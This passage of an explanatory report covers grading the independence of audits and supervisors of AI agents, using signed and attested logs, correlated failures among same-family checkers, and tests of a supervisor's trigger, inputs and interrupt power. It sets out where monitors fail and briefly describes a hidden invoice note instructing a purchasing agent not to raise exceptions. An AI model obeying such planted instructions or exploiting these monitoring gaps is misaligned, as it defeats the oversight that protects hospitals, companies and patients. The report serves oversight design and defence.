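Pooled fees remove much of the financial pressure without requiring each hospital to hire its own tester. If 40 hospitals each paid $25,000 a year into a common fund, its managers would have $1 million a year to spend on testers they chose and assigned. A hospital or vendor that disliked a result could not respond by withholding payment. ADVOCATE already has a similar arrangement, since the government chose and pays its evaluator. The fund's managers must be independent, though, because hospitals or vendors that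 controlled its board could choose lenient testers.

Rotation is cheaper, but the evidence for using it alone is poor. Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, yet false reports were still common. The next client also wanted a lenient auditor, so rotation gave auditors no reason to be stricter. Rotation makes more sense when someone other than the client assigns the auditors. For a supervisory AI, rotation should apply to the human testers, because replacing the AI every three years would mean repeating the integration work and the tests.

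Spot checks can partly make up for a lack of separation between the checker and the team being checked. Suppose a hospital lets the heart agent's operating team decide which flags are false alarms, because nobody else has the knowledge. An outside clinician rechecks a random 20 per cent of the dismissed flags, the same share as in Gujarat. If the team wrongly dismissed ten flags in a month, the clinician would have about an 89 per cent chance of reviewing at least one. The hospital would have to choose the sample after the team had decided, and the clinician should not work for the team or the vendor. The hospital would still need a separate sample of the outputs that the supervisor passed.

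## A proposal to grade independence on three scales

An outside clinician who rechecks a sample of dismissed flags makes a hospital's own review more trustworthy. But the rechecks do not help if the vendor can edit the records the clinician sees, or if the supervisor runs on the heart agent's foundation model. A single label such as "independent" does not show which of these weaknesses an arrangement has.

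In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading each audit from 0 to 3 on organisational ("principal"), technical ("substrate") and evidence independence, and taking the lowest grade as the overall result. They published a revised version in November, after two outsiders had tried the scheme.

### What earns each grade

| Grade | Organisational | Technical | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
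| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Partly separate, but with shared tools | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different vendor and different tools | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Models from several vendors plus a deterministic checker, with all components disclosed and verifiable | Records from attested execution |

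Guardrails are filters that restrict what a model can do. A deterministic checker is a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same input.

If a regulator appoints and pays an auditor who examines an agent using the agent's own model and reports, the audit earns 3 for organisational independence but 0 on the other two scales, so its overall grade is 0. Gujarat's old pollution audits would have earned an organisational grade of 2, because the plants hired and paid outside firms. The experiment would have raised that grade to 3.

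If either side withholds its components, the technical grade cannot exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this rule with the phrase "unknown is not independent". They suggest minimum grades of 1 on every scale for low-risk uses and 2 on every scale for high-risk uses. For safety-critical uses, they suggest minimums of 3 for organisational independence, 2 for technical independence and 3 for evidence.

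The scales also apply when the auditor is an AI. An assessor asks who controls the auditing AI, what it shares with the system that produced the records, and whether anyone could have altered the auditor's own records. The scheme is for audits, but an assessor could grade a gate or a monitor the same way.

### The seven steps

Ghanem and Al-Bander set out a procedure that leaves something for a third party to check at every step.

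| Step | What the auditor records | What a third party can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | The agent's identity, tools, access rights and memory, and the systems it acts on | Whether the list matches the organisation's identity system, its store of passwords and keys, and its network settings |
| 2. Control | Who deploys, pays, hosts and instructs each side | Contracts, payment records and declarations of conflicts of interest |
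| 3. Components | Model family and version, tools, guardrails and hosting on both sides | Model identifiers from attested hardware, and whether the vendors and tools really differ |
| 4. Evidence | The origin and grade of every record the opinion relies on | A sample of records, graded again |
| 5. Probing | Results of planted faults and simulated attacks, run from a system at least one technical grade away | A sample of the probes, run again, and how much of a declared list of threats they covered |
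| 6. Determination | An opinion signed by a named person who has authority to withhold it | That person's authority, and that no AI issued the opinion |
| 7. Report | The opinion, the three grades, the lowest grade and the minimum for the level of risk | Whether the grades meet the minimum, and whether each conclusion traces back to records |

Step 6 would need adapting for a supervisory AI that holds prescriptions, because no one can sign an opinion on each of 10,000 outputs. A named clinician could instead sign a monthly opinion on whether the AI is still fit to make those decisions.

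### Signed logs, attested execution and declared scope

The evidence grade depends on who could alter a record without leaving a trace. At grade 1, the agent cannot secretly edit the log, but the operator or the provider can.

Grade 2 closes that gap with cryptography. Suppose a purchasing agent approves an invoice for £40,000. Software signs the record with a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change. It also computes a short fingerprint of the record and combines it with the fingerprints of other records, pair by pair, until a single value remains. Engineers call this structure a Merkle log and the final value its root. An outside witness keeps a copy of the root. If the operator later changes £40,000 to £4,000, the record no longer produces the root the witness holds. An auditor checks the signature, then an inclusion proof that the record is in the log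 and a consistency proof that the current log still contains everything in the earlier one.

A provider could still write a false record and sign it properly. Grade 3 addresses this with attested execution. The agent runs in an enclave, an isolated part of a processor, and the hardware issues a signed statement of which code and settings ran there. The auditor compares that statement with the published fingerprint of the approved version and confirms that only this version could have used the signing key. An alternative is verifiable inference, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output, but Ghanem and Al-Bander say it is not ready for production use with the largest models.

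Attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code behaved correctly, and it relies on the enclave being secure. It also doesn't verify the input data, so an attested record of a patient's weight is still wrong if someone else was standing on the scale.

A perfectly preserved record can still be incomplete. An attested log might hold every payment that one office approved in March and none from another. In their November revision, Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each record that an opinion relies on to carry a declared scope, a statement of what it covers. If the scope is "all payments in March", an auditor can compare the number of entries with the number of payments on the company's bank statement.

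The overall evidence grade is the lowest grade among the records that the opinion relies on. If an auditor relies on 500 attested records and one crucial log that the provider could edit, the overall grade is 1.

### A duplicate invoice and a rewritten log

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scheme with an AI agent that checks a company's purchasing. It matches each invoice against the purchase order and the record of goods received, and flags exceptions. In one fault, the agent misses a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. In another, an operator rewrites the log of exceptions afterwards. For each fault, they ask how likely an audit is to find and report it.

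In the first audit, the company's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. The audit is graded 1 for organisational independence, 0 for technical independence and 1 for evidence. The second agent catches only 9.9 per cent of the duplicate invoices that the first one missed, and the team reports 60 per cent of those, or 5.9 per cent of all the missed duplicates. The audit finds none of the rewritten logs, because the change would not appear in the provider's logs.

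In the second audit, an outside firm uses another vendor's model and a deterministic program for the matching, and both sides' records are attested. The audit's grades are 2, 3 and 3. The matching program catches every duplicate invoice, and the cryptographic proofs reveal every rewritten log. The firm reports 90 per cent of what it finds, so the audit reports 90 per cent of the cases of each fault.

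These percentages follow from Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions, not from measurements of real audits. They assumed that each system misses 10 per cent of faults on its own, that 90 per cent of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, and that internal teams report 60 per cent of what they find and outside firms 90 per cent. Reasonable changes to the shared-cause figure and the internal team's reporting rate move the 5.9 per cent to anywhere between 2.0 and 15.7 per cent. The calculation also leaves out anything the internal team finds by its own testing. The zero for rewritten logs doesn't depend on these numbers, but it does assume that the auditors have nothing to compare the log with, such as a daily copy of their own that would reveal the change.

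The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that the 90 per cent reporting rate in the invoice example is too high for auditors paid by the client. Auditors there reported only about a third of violations under the old system, compared with about 86 per cent under the new one. Gujarat's regulator was unusually lax, but if an outside firm reported as little of what it found, the rate in the example would fall from 90 per cent to about 33 per cent.

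### One fault that defeats every checker

The 9.9 per cent comes from what statisticians call a common-shock model. Suppose that a shared fault strikes with probability g and makes every checker built on one model miss the error. When it doesn't strike, each checker misses independently with probability q. The probability that k checkers all miss an error is then

P(all k miss) = g + (1 − g) × qᵏ

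Adding checkers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the share of errors that all the checkers miss cannot fall below g, however many a hospital buys.

Ghanem and Al-Bander set g using the beta factor, the share of a checker's misses that come from the shared fault. If each checker misses 10 per cent of errors and the beta factor is 0.90, g is 9 per cent. Two checkers together then miss 9.01 per cent of errors, and a hundred still miss 9 per cent. The table gives the values for each technical grade.

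| Technical grade | Beta factor | Errors that escape any number of similar checkers | Audited system's misses that one auditor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.0% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 4.6% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 85.9% |

In this model, adding a single auditor from another vendor prevents more missed errors than adding any number from the audited system's own family. An agent and one grade 2 auditor together miss 4.9 per cent of errors, while an agent and an unlimited number of auditors from its own family miss 9 per cent. Even with a grade 3 auditor, the pair misses 1.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for two fully independent systems.

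### How far to trust a beta factor of 0.46

Only the grade 2 figure is based on data. It is derived from the correlation of about 0.44 between the errors of Kohli's nine AI judges, and it assumes that each judge misses 10 per cent of errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare it with the range of 0.005 to 0.05 that they cite for diverse electronics. The AI figure is 9 to 92 times higher, but this is only a rough indication that AI checkers share more failures than electronic ones do.

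One reason is that the correlation between the judges also reflects hard cases, whereas engineers' beta factors count only failures with a shared cause. Kohli's judges were also not doing audits, and their error rate on the first set of sentence pairs was about a third, far above the assumed 10 per cent.

Testers also cannot tell from the correlation how many errors all the checkers would miss. Taiko Toeda, who repeated the calculations for a Tokyo company, made this point in a comment, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept it. If errors range smoothly from easy to hard, with no shared fault, nine checkers would all miss 0.94 per cent of them instead of 4.64 per cent, and adding more checkers would keep reducing that share. Testers need panels of at least three checkers to distinguish a smooth range of difficulty from a shared fault, because pairs can produce the same results in both cases.

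Kohli's data allow a rough test of the common-shock formula. Given the error rates and average correlation on the first set of sentence pairs, the formula predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 questions, but they were all wrong on 51. For that panel at least, the formula overestimates the number of errors that no checker catches about threefold.

The correlation also varies from panel to panel, so a single beta factor for "different vendor" cannot be right for every task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Across 68 smaller selections of judges, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, which would give a beta factor of 0.14 to 0.30 on the same 10 per cent assumption. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between 13 judges was 0.49 on two sets of answers and 0.71 on a third.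 GPT-4 produced the reference labels for the third set, which may have made the judges' scores more alike.

The 0.90 for grade 0, which implies a correlation of about 0.89, looks too high for many pairs from one family. *SynthAVE* measured a correlation of 0.53 within families, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed. With 0.53 in place of 0.89, the internal team in the invoice example would report about 25 per cent of the missed duplicates instead of 5.9 per cent. Grade 0 describes two copies of one model with the same prompts and tools, which would probably be more alike than these pairs. Still, the evidence supports the order of the technical grades better than it supports the distances between them.

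### Whether the lowest grade is the right result

Taking the lowest grade assumes that a 1 is about equally bad on every scale. The figures for four more versions of the invoice audit show that this assumption is wrong, at least in the proposal's model.

| Audit | Organisational, technical, evidence | Lowest grade | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm, agent's own model family, signed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90% |
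| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Suggested minimum for high-risk uses | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 90% |

The two audits with a lowest grade of 1 produce different results. The internal team finds and reports most faults of both kinds, while the regulator's auditor finds every duplicate invoice but no rewritten logs. The internal team also reports more duplicate invoices than an audit that just met the high-risk minimum would, yet a buyer who followed that minimum would have to reject the team. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this criticism and now describe their minimum grades as placeholders.

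The result also depends on the boundaries between grades. The organisational scale has no grade for a bank's validators, who work for the same bank as the developers but report to a different executive. If their position became grade 2 and outside firms moved up to grade 3, the outside firm in the invoice example would rise from an overall 2 to an overall 3 with no change to its audit.

Averaging the grades would be worse than taking the minimum. A regulator's auditor with separate technology who relied entirely on the agent's own account would score 3, 3 and 0. The average is 2, but in the model this audit finds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared rules for combining the grades across all 64 combinations, judging each audit by the fault it was least likely to find and report. The average overrated the audit in 92 per cent of combinations and the minimum in 27 per cent. Multiplying the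 three grades overrated it in only 16 per cent but underrated it in 34 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the minimum. Their remaining reasons for preferring the minimum are that it is easy to read and points to the weakest scale.

When two audits have different lowest grades, the one whose lowest grade is higher does better on its least detectable fault in 70.5 per cent of pairs, equally well in 24.2 per cent, and worse in 5.4 per cent. The lowest grade is therefore useful as a quick warning, but a buyer choosing between two supervisors needs all three grades, and Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish them.

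Publishing three numbers would also improve some existing rules. The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026 for public bodies, lists tests by outside experts or separate teams among the ways to reduce risk. A public body could record such a test and lower its risk score even if the testers used a model from the same family as the system they tested. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only organisational independence.

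### Whether vendors will disclose their components

Undisclosed components can score no higher than 1, which is below the high-risk minimum, so a vendor with a truly separate system has a reason to disclose its components. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to contest the rule, and some vendors will not have the information they need to comply.

The rule has the opposite effect on a vendor whose supervisor uses the same model as the system it watches. The technical grade is 0 if that vendor discloses everything, but an assessor may award a 1 if it discloses nothing. In the proposal's model, a grade 1 auditor makes nearly three times as many catches as a grade 0 auditor, so secrecy could make the worst supervisors look better. Grading undisclosed components 0 until the vendor proves otherwise would remove this incentive to withhold information, although it would be harsh on vendors who cannot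 get the information.

Disclosures can also be out of date or wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that reached users with most of its rules silently unloaded. A list of components would still have included the package. An assessor therefore needs to know which settings were active while the system was running, and can test a particular rule by submitting a case it should block.

### What a deterministic checker leaves uncovered

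The 90 per cent for duplicate invoices depends on a program that compares quantities, prices and deliveries. The program rejects a second invoice for the same delivery, whatever its payee details, because there is no second delivery to match it. But if a warehouse worker recorded the delivery twice, the program will match both invoices and approve both payments.

Many faults have no such rule. For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice note telling the agent not to raise an exception. The matching program does not read notes, so finding this attack depends on the auditor's language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that the outside firm has a 77.3 per cent chance of finding and reporting it, assuming that models from several vendors rarely fail together. If the extra vendors bring no such benefit and only the matching program separates grade 3 from grade 2, the chance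 falls to 45.8 per cent, the same as for the high-risk minimum.

Fixed rules may also catch only a small share of the errors in regulated decisions, so a supervisor could earn a technical grade of 3 because of a program that covers little of its work. Assessors can avoid this by giving a separate technical grade for each kind of error.

### False alarms and missing measurements

The percentages in the invoice example don't account for false alarms, so an auditor could score perfectly by flagging every invoice. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and ask auditors to report their false-alarm rate wherever it has been measured.

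They also cite another result by Toeda, which shows that a second checker can make matters worse. In the earlier hospital example, the supervisor passes 9,230 outputs, 15 of which are errors. Suppose a second supervisor misses the same 15 errors and wrongly holds 5 per cent of the correct outputs. Clinicians then have 461 more cases to review, and the error rate among the outputs that pass both supervisors rises from 0.16 to 0.17 per cent.

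Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which sells verification services, applied the scheme to the company's own published records and gave them a 2 for organisational independence and a 2 for evidence. As Hillier notes, a company that grades itself is at organisational grade 0. Certisyn also tested its checking tool on 60 clean cases and found no false flags. Publishing this kind of test is useful, but 60 cases cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 5 per cent. The study did not test audits of AI agents.

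The scheme's biggest gap is the lack of a trial on real agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting faults in test agents, having auditors at each technical grade look for them, and measuring the beta factor separately for each kind of fault. This would show whether higher technical grades go with fewer shared misses. They also warn that anyone who proposes such a framework may have an interest in the market for audits.

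### A test of how the supervision works

*Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026 by the governance adviser Shankar S, proposes a simpler approach. It responds to draft advice on AI in finance from the Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Shankar S proposes asking whether three things are independent of the monitored system: the trigger for a review, the information the reviewer sees, and the power to interrupt. If any of them is not, a bank should treat the arrangement as part of the system, not as oversight of it.

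The trigger is the easiest to get wrong. In one of the Board's examples, a person steps in when an AI reports low confidence in its output. Shankar S objects that the system produces this confidence score itself, so a system that is confidently wrong will never prompt anyone to step in. If many banks relied on confidence scores from one badly calibrated foundation model, they would all make worse decisions at the same time and fail to notice.

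Testers could apply each question to ARPA-H's heart agent in a simulated hospital:

- **Trigger.** They make the heart agent propose harmful doses with high stated confidence. If the supervisor examines these less closely than hesitant proposals, its trigger depends on the heart agent.
- **Information.** They leave the patient's original message unchanged but alter the heart agent's summary of it. If the supervisor's verdict follows the summary, its information depends on the heart agent.
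- **Power to interrupt.** They freeze the heart agent's software so that it ignores commands while its orders are still in the queue. If the orders reach the pharmacy after the supervisor has tried to stop them, the supervisor needs the heart agent's cooperation.

These tests need no access to the vendor's components, and a hospital could repeat them after every update. They would also expose a fault that the three grades can fail to show. A supervisor with a 3 on every scale might see only the cases that the heart agent refers to it. Its records would be genuine and its technology would be separate, but only the declared scope would show that it never examined the other cases.

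The proposal is one adviser's argument, and he reports no trials of it. It does not cover who pays the supervisor's vendor. The three tests above also would not detect a shared foundation model, because a supervisor can examine every case, read the original records and stop any order, yet still misread an old note about potassium in the same way as the heart agent. Finding that weakness requires counting the errors the two systems share.
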